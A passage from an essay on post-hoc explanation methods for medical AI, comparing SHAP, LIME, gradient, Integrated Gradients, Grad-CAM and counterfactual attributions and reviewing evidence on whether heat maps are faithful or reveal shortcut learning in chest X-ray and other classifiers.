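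The hard part is defining *v(S)*, the model's output when only the features in *S* are known. A finding can be absent, but every patient has some blood pressure, so it is unclear what the output "without" blood pressure should be. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes three common definitions. One replaces the missing features with fixed reference values. The *marginal* version averages the output over the values that the missing features take in the population, and the *conditional* version averages it only over people who share the patient's known values. The marginal and conditional versions generally agree only if the features are independent.

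Suppose half of all patients have both findings and half have neither. The average risk is then 0.35, which leaves 0.25 to divide between the findings. The marginal version gives 0.15 to A and 0.10 to B. The conditional version gives 0.125 to each, because in this population anyone who has one finding also has the other.

Neither is obviously better. The marginal version runs the model on patients with A but not B, who don't exist in this population. The conditional version would divide the credit equally even if the model ignored B. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP with conditional averages, but many of their approximations assume independence, which amounts to using marginal averages. Sarpong and Commey conclude that "there is no assumption-free feature-attribution method" and want researchers to report their assumptions along with the heat map or ranking. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026)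 proves that no ranking of all the correlated features can be both faithful and stable when developers retrain the model.

### Gradients and Integrated Gradients

Gradient saliency maps are older and simpler. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, start from a linear model, in which the size of each pixel's weight is a natural measure of its importance. A neural network isn't linear, but very close to a particular image *I₀* it behaves almost as if it were. The score *S* for a class such as pneumonia is approximately

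S(I) ≈ wᵀI + b, where w = ∂S/∂I at I₀

The saliency map shows the absolute value of *w* at each pixel, taking the largest value across the colour channels if there are several. Computing it takes one backward pass through the network, so it is very fast. Because the map uses absolute values, it doesn't show whether making a pixel lighter in the image would raise or lower the pneumonia score.

The two-finding model has a gradient only if its inputs can take values between 0 ("absent") and 1 ("present"). The simplest formula that fits its four outputs is 0.1 + 0.2A + 0.1B + 0.2AB. For the patient with both findings, the gradient is 0.4 for A and 0.3 for B. These are rates of change, not shares of a total, so they can sum to more than the 0.5 rise in the model's output.

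Grad-CAM, which produced PneuNet's heat maps, also relies on gradients. *Grad-CAM* (2016) describes how the method follows the gradient of a class score back only as far as the network's last convolutional layer, where each cell summarises a whole region of the image. The software stretches the resulting coarse map over the X-ray, so the smooth warm areas a radiologist sees are partly a product of the stretching. To check whether such a map depends on the network at all, researchers can randomise the network's parameters and see whether the map changes.

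Plain gradients can miss important features. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of an output that rises from 0 to 1 as *x* does, then stays at 1. At *x* = 2 the gradient is zero, although *x* is the only reason the output isn't 0. A network that assigns a diagnosis a probability near 1 may be on a similar plateau, where small changes to any pixel make no difference.

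Their solution, Integrated Gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight path from a baseline *x′*, often a black image, to the actual input *x*:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ [∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ] dα

In practice, the computer calculates the gradient at 20 to 300 points along the path and averages the results. The attributions add up to the model's output for the input minus its output for the baseline. In the two-finding example, going from neither finding to both gives attributions of 0.3 for A and 0.2 for B, the same as the Shapley values.

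The two methods can give different results. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a model that outputs the smaller of two inputs, with a baseline of zero for both. If the inputs are 1 and 3, Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the first, while the Shapley method gives half to each. They call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one result over the other. They also argue that Integrated Gradients is the only method of its kind to satisfy certain axioms, but other researchers found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) provides four sets of axioms that each identify it uniquely.

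The baseline can matter a great deal in radiology. Integrated Gradients multiplies by the difference between a pixel's value and its baseline, so with a black baseline, a black pixel gets an attribution of zero however strongly the network depends on it. A collapsed lung often shows up on an X-ray as a dark area without the usual lung markings, because air looks dark. With a black baseline, the method would tend to give that area low attributions even if the network had based its diagnosis on it.

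### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) trained a small network to predict diabetes risk in women of Pima heritage. In one counterfactual for this network, a woman's score would have been 0.51 if her insulin level two hours after a glucose test had been 154.3.

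To find a counterfactual *x′* for an input *x* and a desired output *y′*, they solve

min over x′, max over λ: λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term pushes the output towards *y′*, and the second keeps *x′* close to *x*. The computer raises λ step by step until the output is close enough to *y′*. The distance *d* is the sum of the changes in all the variables, each divided by how much that variable typically varies. This distance tends to produce explanations that change only one or two variables.

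The choice of distance can change the explanation. Wachter and colleagues also trained a network to predict law students' first-year grades, and asked what changes would bring one student's slightly above-average prediction down to the average. With ordinary squared distance, the answer was to lower the student's earlier grade average from 3.1 to 1.5 and leave the entrance exam score almost unchanged. With the rescaled distance, it was to lower the exam score from 39 to 34 and leave the grade average unchanged.

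In the two-finding example, the counterfactual depends on the threshold. If the hospital treats patients with a risk above 0.25, removing A would have changed the decision to treat this patient, but removing B would not, since it leaves a risk of 0.3. If the threshold is 0.5, removing either finding would have been enough.

Wachter and colleagues compare a counterfactual to a statement about what would change a person's mind. Such statements "only describe S's beliefs, which need not reflect reality", where S is the person. The researchers' method also uses no causal model. The diabetes explanation means that the network would have scored the woman differently at a different insulin level, not that changing her insulin would change her risk.

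### What the calculations leave out

The methods that give a number to each finding produce these results for the same model and the same patient:

| Method | A | B | What the numbers measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, with closer variants weighted more | 0.33 | 0.23 | slopes of the best-fitting linear model |
| SHAP, compared with having neither finding | 0.30 | 0.20 | average change when the finding joins |
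| SHAP, marginal | 0.15 | 0.10 | the same, compared with the average patient |
| SHAP, conditional | 0.125 | 0.125 | the same, using only combinations that occur |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.30 | 0.20 | change built up on the way from neither finding to both |
| Gradient | 0.40 | 0.30 | rate of change at this patient |

None of these rows is a mistake. They are correct answers to different questions about the model.

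None of these calculations used outcome data. Every number in the table comes from the model's four outputs and, in two of the rows, from how common the findings are. The table would be the same whether 60% or only 5% of patients with both findings had the disease, although the model's estimate of 0.6 would be accurate in the first case and far too high in the second. The table alone therefore cannot show how accurate the model is. LIME fits its regression to labelled examples, but the labels are the opaque model's own outputs, not patient outcomes.

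Ribeiro and colleagues don't claim otherwise. In the flu example, the doctor supplies the missing knowledge of which symptoms go with flu. But the doctor's judgement can be wrong even if the explanation is perfectly faithful.

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, give an example of a *suppressor variable*, which improves a prediction although it has no statistical association with the outcome. Suppose a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age, and normal blood pressure rises with age. A good model will use age, the suppressor variable, to work out how far a patient's blood pressure is above normal.

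Suppose, using invented numbers, that the score is pressure minus half the patient's age. For a linear model with independent features, the SHAP value of a feature is its weight times the feature's distance from its average. If the average age is 50, an 80-year-old gets −0.5 × 30 = −15 for age. Removing age would make the model worse, but a doctor who knows that the disease has nothing to do with age might well take the −15 as a sign that the model is faulty. Haufe and colleagues report that LIME, SHAP, Integrated Gradients, gradients and counterfactuals can all give importance to suppressors.

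The −15 is correct because the model does use age. An unexpected feature in an explanation is therefore weaker evidence against a model than it looks.

### A theorem about feature attributions

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves that feature attributions may not answer some natural questions about a model. For example, a clinician could be wrong to conclude from a large attribution for glucose that a somewhat lower glucose level would have lowered the score. A developer could likewise be wrong to conclude from an attribution near zero that the model isn't sensitive to a suspicious feature.

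The theorem covers methods with two properties, which SHAP and Integrated Gradients both have:

- *Completeness*: the attributions sum to the output for this input minus the output for the baseline, or minus the average output if the baseline is a whole population.
- *Linearity*: if a model is a weighted sum of simpler models, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs.

Bilodeau and colleagues treat drawing a conclusion from an attribution as a hypothesis test. One hypothesis might be that a small change in glucose changes the model's output, and the other that it doesn't. The user applies some rule to the attribution to choose between them. The rule's sensitivity is the probability that it detects a change in models where there is one, and its specificity is the probability that it reports no change in models where there is none. Both are worst-case figures over all the models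 the user can't rule out.

Someone who ignored the attribution and tossed a coin would have a sensitivity and a specificity of 50% each. With a biased coin, one could go up only as much as the other went down. The theorem is that no rule can do better:

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A model with one feature, spread evenly between −1 and 1 in the population, shows why. Because there are no other features, completeness requires the feature's attribution to equal the model's output minus the average output.

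If the output equals the feature, the average output is 0. The attribution at a feature value of 0 is therefore also 0, although the output changes as fast there as it does anywhere else. If the output is instead 1 for feature values above 0 and 0 for values below, the average output is 0.5. The attribution at a feature value of 0.5 is then 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, although small changes to the feature don't change the output.

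At the value 0.5, the first model has an attribution of 0.5 − 0 = 0.5, the same as the second, but only one model's output responds to small changes. Any rule that uses only the attribution will report a change with the same probability for both models, so it can't distinguish them any better than a coin flip.

The general proof uses the same idea. The attribution compares the patient with a whole reference population, but the question is about how the model behaves near the patient. Changing the model far from the patient shifts the average, and with it the attribution, without changing the model's behaviour nearby. Two models with opposite behaviour near the patient can therefore have identical attributions. Linearity extends the argument from one feature to many.

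This assumes that the question concerns a region around the patient that excludes part of the reference population, and that the class of possible models includes models that behave alike near the patient but differently elsewhere. Neural networks easily satisfy the second assumption.

Even the sign of an attribution may not match the direction of the feature's local effect. If the output in the example above is the square of the feature, the two differ half the time. At a feature value of 0.3, for instance, the attribution is 0.09 − 0.33 = −0.24, but raising the feature would raise the output.

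A worst-case theorem doesn't show whether the models people actually train behave this badly, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on trained neural networks. They compared the conclusions a user would draw from the attributions with what the networks did when the inputs changed. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were often not much better than guessing, so the problem doesn't seem to be confined to contrived functions.

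### When a local explanation is informative

The theorem does not apply to some cases. If the user knows that the model is linear, they can recover a feature's weight by dividing its SHAP value by the difference between the patient's value for that feature and the average, unless the two are equal. If the question is about infinitesimally small changes, the gradient gives the answer by definition, but few clinical questions are about changes that small.

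Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, extend the negative result to more methods and work out when it stops applying. They start with all the models the user considers possible and keep those that give the observed output for this patient. From these, they keep only the models whose explanation for this patient would also match the observed one. The explanation is *informative* if this second step narrows down what the model could predict for other patients.

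By this standard, gradients and counterfactuals are uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, and SHAP is uninformative if the model could be a decision tree of any depth. This remains true for any finite number of explanations. A gradient gives the slope at one point, but a sufficiently flexible function can have that slope there and take any value a short distance away.

The same explanations become informative if the model is known to be simple enough. SHAP is informative for trees of limited depth, and gradients are informative for functions with low slopes and curvature. Suppose the slope for one feature is 0.4 at a patient's data point, and the user knows that the slope can't change by more than 0.1 per unit of that feature. Raising the feature by one unit must then raise the output by between 0.35 and 0.45. This range depends on the bound of 0.1, which has to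 come from the design of the model or from separate tests because the gradient doesn't contain it.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend the more direct method of running the model many times on suitably changed inputs, which can usually answer a user's specific question about the model. For example, a user can find out whether a lower glucose level would lower the score by reducing the glucose value in the input and running the model again.

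This works well for a table of blood results. It is harder for an X-ray, because somebody has to decide what the lung would look like without the opacity. Covering the opacity with a grey patch produces an image unlike any in the network's training data, and Sundararajan and colleagues warn that a score may drop for that reason alone. The runs also don't require the patients' actual diagnoses, so thousands of them could show precisely how a model responds to an opacity without showing how often its pneumonia predictions are correct.

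## Whether an explanation matches the model it describes

Ideally, researchers would check whether a heat map is faithful by comparing it with a true account of what the network did. They usually don't have that account, and if they did, they wouldn't need the heat map. Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, call this the ground-truth problem. Researchers instead damage the model and see whether the explanation changes, delete the features the explanation marks as important and see whether the output changes, or build a case where they already know the answer.

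### Randomising the model

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) took trained image classifiers and replaced their weights with random numbers, one layer at a time from the output end, until nothing the networks had learned remained. At each stage they drew a saliency map and measured how closely it resembled the original map. In a second test, they trained networks on data with shuffled labels. These networks memorised their training images but could only guess at the labels of new ones.

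A map that stays the same as the network's layers are randomised can't depend on what the network has learned. Maps stayed the same for Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient map that discards negative values on the way back through the network, and for Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies those values by Grad-CAM's. Plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed, as they should. Integrated Gradients maps changed only partly. The signs of their values became random almost as soon as the researchers randomised the top layers, but the outline of a bird was still visible after they had randomised several blocks of layers.

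The networks trained on shuffled labels are more worrying, because some of their maps looked sensible even though the networks were useless on new images. Guided Backpropagation highlighted most of a handwritten zero, and Adebayo and colleagues think an analyst could mistake the Integrated Gradients map for one from a properly trained network. They also ran an edge detector, which marks the outlines in a picture without using any network, and its output looked strikingly like some of the saliency maps.

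A network with random weights is about as unreliable as a classifier can be. If a method draws the same map for this network as for the trained one, the map's likelihood ratio for telling them apart is 1. Passing the test is much less informative than failing it, because a method that distinguishes a trained network from a random one could still be unable to distinguish a network that depends on the lungs from one that depends on differences between scanners. A hospital may have to make the second choice, but not the first.

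Even a failure isn't always conclusive. *Sanity Checks* used images that often showed one main object by itself, so maps of a trained network and a random one might both outline it. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeats the test with images of two objects, only one of which determines the label. Guided Backpropagation passes this version, because its maps highlight the object that determines the label and look different for a random network.

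*Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2020) reports different results again, this time on chest X-rays. A method passed if randomising the network changed its map at least as much as switching to another patient's X-ray typically did. Guided Backpropagation and Grad-CAM passed, while XRAI, which scores whole regions rather than single pixels, failed. Five of the eight methods failed on pneumothorax, but only two failed on pneumonia. A company that says its heat maps have "passed the sanity checks" should therefore also say which images and pass mark it used.

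### Deleting what the explanation marks

Deletion tests are closer to what a radiologist wants to know, because they concern the output for a particular image. A deletion test removes the patches that the map ranks highest, a few at a time, and records how fast the network's confidence falls. An insertion test starts from an empty image and puts the patches back. For feature attributions in general, Sarpong and Commey describe two related measures. *Comprehensiveness* is the drop in the prediction after removing the top features, and *sufficiency* is the drop after removing everything else. If the attribution is faithful, the first drop should be large and the second small.

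It is difficult to define what "removing" part of an image means. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) tested seven explanation methods on a transformer network that sorts breast MRI scans into malignant, benign and no lesion. They removed patches either by painting them black or by making the network skip them, which transformers can do. The scores below are areas under the confidence curve, so a lower score means that confidence fell faster and the explanation map was more faithful.

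| Order in which patches were removed | Painted black | Skipped by the network |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.512 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.417 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.336 |

Blacking out patches in Grad-CAM's order was barely better than blacking them out at random. The black was far darker than anything in a real scan, so the network probably lost confidence because the images were strange, whichever patches were missing. When the same network skipped the patches instead, the same maps clearly beat the random order for all three methods.

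Poolpol and colleagues' best maps were fairly faithful descriptions of a network that was right about only 57% of the test scans. As they point out, the low accuracy doesn't invalidate the test of faithfulness, because faithfulness concerns only what the model does.

Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed a different solution to the problem of strange images. As *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) describes it, researchers delete the marked pixels from the training images and train a new classifier on what remains. If the pixels were important, its accuracy should fall steeply. Several popular methods did little better than random on this test. But the maps explained the original classifier, and the test measures the new one. It therefore shows whether the marked pixels contain information about the label, which the original classifier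 might have ignored.

Medical vision-language models answer questions about an image in words, and developers increasingly present the models' *attention*, the weight they give to each part of the image, as an explanation. In *Attention Without Grounding*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) applied a deletion test to these models. They covered each of 256 image patches in turn, recorded how much the model's preference for its answer weakened, and compared the results with the attention map. For MedGemma, a medical model from Google, the correlation was −0.098, which is close to zero. Integrated Gradients matched the deletion results no better than attention did.

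Another model, LLaVA-RAD, had a positive correlation of 0.137, but 99.1% of its answers were the same without the image, so it made hardly any use of the image that attention could explain. On a second set of X-rays, MedGemma's correlation was about +0.06. The safest conclusion is that attention was almost unrelated to which patches mattered, not that it systematically pointed to the wrong ones.

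The sign of a SHAP value may be less trustworthy than its size. Clinicians rely on the sign when they read from a chart that something raised or lowered the risk. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compares SHAP values for 116 of a model's internal features with the effects of changing those features. The sizes were weakly correlated, at 0.256, but the correlation between the signs was −0.054, which is indistinguishable from zero.

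Deletion also works poorly when information is duplicated. Suppose a model gives a higher score when either of two signs is present. Deleting one sign from a patient who has both doesn't change the score, so a map that marks that sign will look unfaithful, even though the sign alone would have been enough to raise the score.

### Building a case with a known answer

A researcher can instead create data in which, for example, only glucose determines the outcome, train a model on it, and check whether the explanation ranks glucose first. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) runs a benchmark of this kind on synthetic tables and finds that no attribution method is best in all the conditions it covers. The test with two objects in each image works the same way, because the researchers chose which object would determine the label.

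Even here, the true explanation isn't quite certain. If insulin rises and falls with glucose in the synthetic data, the model may have learned to use insulin, and an explanation that names insulin would be correct. *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* (2026) addresses this by checking the model first. It edits each region that experts have marked on chest X-rays and keeps only the cases where the edit changes the model's answer. In those cases, the model does depend on the region, so a faithful map should highlight it. The excluded cases are presumably those where the model depends on something unexpected, which is where a clinician would most want a faithful map.

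In the formula for the likelihood ratio, *a* is the probability of a lung-centred map when a model depends on the lungs, and *b* is the probability of one when it doesn't. Researchers could estimate both by training some networks that must use the lungs and some that can't, then finding the proportion of lung-centred maps in each group. The estimates would apply only to networks and films similar to those tested.

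### Hidden bias and disagreement

None of these tests accounts for deliberate deception. In 2020, Dylan Slack and colleagues showed that the builder of a biased model can make LIME and SHAP hide the bias. Both methods run the model on artificial inputs, so a model that recognises those inputs can give unbiased outputs for them and still discriminate against real patients. The explanation will then describe the unbiased behaviour. A test on the hospital's own patients is harder to defeat this way because it measures the model's behaviour on real cases.

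Explanations can also conflict when no one is trying to mislead. Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues named this the disagreement problem in 2022, and it persists. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, measured how strongly three kinds of map concentrated on the chest. For a convolutional network, the Grad-CAM and SHAP scores correlated at 0.66 to 0.79, but LIME's scores correlated with theirs at only 0.06 to 0.45. For a transformer, LIME and SHAP agreed fairly well with each other but less well with Grad-CAM.

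Some disagreement between explanation methods is harmless because the methods measure different things, as they did for the model with two findings. But a radiologist normally sees only one map, and what it shows depends partly on which method the software company chose.

Schuster and Boge propose trusting an explanation only if it is robust in two ways. First, each method must give similar explanations for similar cases and different explanations for clearly different ones. Second, several methods with the same goal must agree. They cite saliency maps that fail the first requirement, including some that change when researchers add a constant to every input value, even though the network's prediction stays the same.

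Explanations should also differ when the models they describe differ. XRAI was the most repeatable method that Arun and colleagues tested. When they trained the same kind of network twice, XRAI's two sets of pneumonia maps had an average similarity of 0.836, where 1 means identical, against 0.270 for the worst method. But XRAI's maps also stayed similar when they randomised the network, so part of this consistency presumably came from the X-ray rather than the model. Two networks with the same accuracy may also use different features, in which case faithful maps should differ.

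Schuster and Boge accept that consistent explanations can still be wrong and that researchers have not yet measured how strongly robustness correlates with correctness. Their criteria are therefore more useful for rejecting explanations than for confirming them.

### Comparing heat maps with radiologists' markings

Medical researchers often judge a heat map by comparing it with the area a radiologist would mark. Saporta, Gui and colleagues did this in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022). Ridley, in *Solving the 'black box'*, reports that they compared seven methods with radiologists on ten common findings, and that every method did worse. The gap between Grad-CAM and the radiologists was widest for findings that were small or had complex shapes, and Grad-CAM located findings better when the model was more confident.

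Chapagai and colleagues used 520 marked findings from the same collection of X-rays to test their own networks. They counted a hit when the hottest point of the map fell inside the marked area. Radiologists who marked a single point scored 88.8%, while Grad-CAM scored 57.5% with the convolutional network and 38.1% with the transformer.

Arun and colleagues used a stricter score, which reaches 1 only if the map ranks every pixel inside the marked area above every pixel outside it. They also scored a network trained to locate the disease and a map made by averaging the marked areas of earlier patients.

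| | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Worst saliency method | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Best saliency method (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Average of earlier markings | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Network trained to locate the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |

The averaged map is the same for every patient and is unrelated to the classifier, yet for pneumonia it scored higher than seven of the eight saliency methods. A high score on this kind of test therefore can't show that a map is faithful. XRAI, the only method that scored higher than the averaged map on both diseases, failed the randomisation test on both.

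A low score doesn't show that a map is unfaithful either, since a faithful map of a network that relies on chest drains will highlight the drains, not the marked lung. The comparison measures plausibility, and a mismatch could come from the map or the model. In the breast MRI study, most of the methods designed to explain a particular diagnosis highlighted the lesion in malignant scans, but their deletion scores differed widely.

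Plausible maps could still be useful if they accompanied correct outputs more often than incorrect ones. Chapagai and colleagues tested this. They trained their networks on X-rays from NIH and examined 303,768 decisions per network at NIH, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. For each map, they divided the share of the heat on the chest by the share of the image the chest occupied. They then calculated the AUC of this ratio for distinguishing correct alarms from false ones.

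For the convolutional network's Grad-CAM maps, the result was 0.484 at NIH, 0.487 at Stanford and 0.618 in Hanoi. The network's confidence did better at all three, with 0.646, 0.607 and 0.685. In Hanoi, 56.6% of the alarms were false. Keeping only the more confident half cut this to 42.1%, while keeping the half with the most chest-centred maps cut it to 50.3%. At NIH, selecting by the maps slightly increased the share of false alarms. A rule fitted at NIH that combined confidence with the maps did worse in Hanoi than confidence alone.

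Chapagai and colleagues suggest that a confident false alarm comes from something in the chest that resembles disease, so its map is as well placed as that of a correct alarm. Their measure is coarse, since a map can highlight the chest and still miss the lesion, and they didn't test how radiologists would use the maps. But for this measure, the likelihood ratio for a single output was close to 1 at two of the three sites.

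### Whether an approximation can still inform

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that post-hoc explanations must be wrong, because an explanation that matched the model completely would equal the model, and nobody would need the original. In a 2021 article on explanations in healthcare, Babic and colleagues called them "fool's gold" that offers only "ersatz" understanding. In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) argue that a simpler model used to explain another is either unfaithful to it or of unknown faithfulness. They would rather have experts check AI predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes.

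Rudin's argument seems too quick, because an explanation can leave things out without getting anything wrong. "Without finding A, this patient's risk would have been 0.2" is exactly true of the model with two findings, and nobody could use that sentence in place of the model. Some heat maps are exact too. In a network like the convolutional one in Chapagai and colleagues' study, the map behind Grad-CAM, before the software discards its negative values, satisfies

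Σ M(u, v) = H · W · (z − b)

where *M(u, v)* is the value in each cell of a map with *H* rows and *W* columns, *z* is the network's score for the disease and *b* is a constant. The map is the score itself, spread out over the image. This is about as close a connection with the model as a critic could ask for, and the maps were still poor at identifying false alarms.

Other philosophers share Holm's view that an explanation can simplify a model and still be useful. Andrés Páez compares such explanations to Newtonian physics, which is strictly false but still helps an engineer understand why a bridge collapsed. Will Fleisher argues that LIME can convey some of a model's causal patterns while being wrong about others.

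In *XAI and philosophical work on explanation*, Knoks and Raleigh agree that a simplified explanation can in principle give some genuine understanding, but they doubt that anyone could tell when it does. An engineer using Newtonian physics knows what it leaves out and when the omission would start to matter. Nobody knows how a neural network turns its input into its output, so nobody knows what LIME has left out or for which patients the omission will matter. Deletion tests and planted rules reduce this ignorance, but only for the inputs and models that researchers have tested.

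*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) replies that approximations are legitimate if researchers state their limits and test the hypotheses they suggest. Oh's example is a study of pancreas tissue by Lukas Klein and colleagues. Explanations of their model pointed to fat cells, among other things. The researchers then measured distances in the tissue and found that the clusters of hormone-producing cells were closer to fat cells in people with type 2 diabetes. The evidence for the hypothesis came from these measurements, not from the explanation that suggested it. Oh also assumes from the start that the model is a good approximation of the phenomenon. A hospital deciding whether to trust a model can't assume this, because that is what it is trying to find out.

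Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2026) give the defence closest to clinical practice in *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI*. They argue that explanations can give doctors a *functional* understanding of a model, meaning an ability to predict how its outputs would change with its inputs. They also point out that people rely on human experts even though the experts' explanations often don't match how they reached their judgements. This is true, but people rely on an experienced radiologist largely because of the radiologist's training and record, so the comparison supports computational reliabilism at least as well. Hatherley and colleagues accept that explanations may be unable to justify a model's outputs, and suggest also giving clinicians information about the model's reliability.

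Showing that explanations provide understanding therefore does not show that they are evidence of reliability. Oh counts even finding that a model behaves in a scientifically unsound way as a gain in knowledge, and such a finding, like the discovery of the penalty for red sports cars, is a reason to rely on the model less.

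## How well explanations reveal reliance on shortcuts

An explanation that exposes a shortcut gives a hospital a clear reason to distrust a model. Local explanations have had their best-known successes in exposing shortcuts. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to show that the classifier for wolves and huskies relied on snow. In 2019, Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues examined a classifier that told horses from cars, and their heat maps highlighted a photographer's watermark, which predicted the answer because it was more common in the horse pictures. Researchers often call this fault the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unrelated signals.

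Lapuschkin and colleagues made their maps with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, describe how it works. The method starts with the network's output score and works back one layer at a time. At each step, it divides the share of every neuron *j* among the neurons that fed into it, in proportion to their contributions *z*:

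Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) · Rⱼ

At the end, every pixel has a number, and the numbers sum to the output score.

In 2021, Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee studied models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays. They combined explanations with external tests and concluded that the models had selected "shortcuts over signal". The two kinds of evidence are stronger together than either is alone. If accuracy drops at an outside hospital, the cause could be different patients, equipment or labelling, and a heat map can suggest which of these to investigate. A suspicious heat map doesn't show that accuracy will drop anywhere, but an external test can show whether it does.

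None of these cases shows how often explanations miss a shortcut. Someone who notices nothing strange in a faulty model's heat maps has nothing to publish, and may go on to use the model. Snow and watermarks are also easy to recognise once a heat map highlights them. Researchers need models whose faults they already know to count the misses.

### Planted tags, stripes and blur

Four years after the randomisation tests, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, deliberately built faults into the models they tested. They asked whether an engineer who received a network for detecting knee arthritis, without knowing that it relied on a hospital's tag, could discover this from the network's explanations.

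They trained networks on three tasks: estimating bone age from X-rays of children's hands, grading arthritis from knee X-rays, and distinguishing ten dog breeds. In some training sets, they altered the images of one class by adding a hospital tag, adding a pair of vertical stripes, or blurring the background. For example, they pasted the tag on the hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty.

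To confirm that a network had learned the shortcut, they calculated a *spurious score*. For a signal such as the tag, and the class *j* that it goes with, the score is

P(output is *j* once the signal is added | output was not *j* before)

A score of 0.9 means that adding the tag changes the network's answer to "pre-puberty" in nine out of ten cases where it had given another answer. A network counted as faulty if it scored above 0.85 for one of the signals, and as sound if it scored below 0.1 for all three signals and every class.

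They then drew heat maps with plain gradients, Integrated Gradients, Guided Backpropagation and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients over 50 noisy copies of an image. To compare the maps, they used a similarity index that is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for random ones. By their rule of thumb, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate, and anything above 0.75 is high. They used the index in three measures:

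- The *detection measure* compares the faulty network's map of a tagged image with an ideal map that marks only the tag. A high value means that the method can confirm a shortcut that the user already suspects.
- The *cause-for-concern measure* compares the faulty and sound networks' maps of an image *without* the tag. If it is high, a user who has only such images is unlikely to notice a problem.
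- The *false-alarm measure* compares the faulty and sound networks' maps of a tagged image. If it is high, the sound network is likely to look faulty too. A variant compares the sound network's map with the ideal one.

These are the results for hand X-rays and the planted tag:

| Method | Detection | Cause for concern | False alarm | False alarm, against ideal map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
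| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.61 |

If a user already suspects the tag, the maps are moderately good at confirming the fault, provided the user draws them for images that contain the tag and for the class that the tag goes with. But with these methods, a highlighted tag is weaker evidence of a shortcut than it looks, because the sound networks' maps also highlighted the tag, even though these networks did not rely on it. For the dog breeds, the sound networks' gradient maps resembled the ideal map slightly more than the faulty networks' did (0.76 against 0.71).

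The maps did much worse with the blur. Detection was between 0.13 and 0.21 for the hand X-rays and never above 0.35 for the knees and dogs. The size of the drop is uncertain because an appendix to the paper also lists much higher values, from 0.49 to 0.92, for what seems to be the same comparison on hand X-rays. Even a perfect map would only mark the whole background, and the user would still have to guess that the blur mattered rather than, say, the brightness.

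Adebayo and colleagues also tried two other kinds of explanation. Concept tests measure how sensitive a model's output is to a concept that the user defines with example images, such as "wrist" or "hospital tag". These tests detected the tag and the stripes with few false alarms, but only when the researchers tested for them specifically. The scores for ordinary parts of the hand did not differ significantly between faulty and sound networks.

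Training-point rankings list the training images that most influenced an output. For a tagged test image, a faulty network's list contains more tagged images, but the user has to think to test a tagged image. The list also contains more images of the correct class, which people might take as a sign that the network works well.

The last part of the study was an experiment with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before. They looked at a dog-breed classifier, with one kind of explanation or none, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend it for use. One randomly chosen group received a warning about possible shortcuts, and the other did not. The median ratings were:

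| Explanation | Sound, no warning | Faulty, no warning | Sound, warning | Faulty, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heat maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept tests | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training-point rankings | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

No group clearly rejected the faulty classifier without a warning, and only the people who had concept tests did so with one. Adebayo and colleagues take this as a reason to doubt all three kinds of explanation. The results in the table are slightly more favorable to heat maps. Even without a warning, people with heat maps gave the faulty classifier a median rating one point lower than the sound one, while people without explanations rated the two the same. The maps seem to have made people hesitate, which is somewhat useful but might not stop a hospital from installing the model.

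### Evidence that people cannot see

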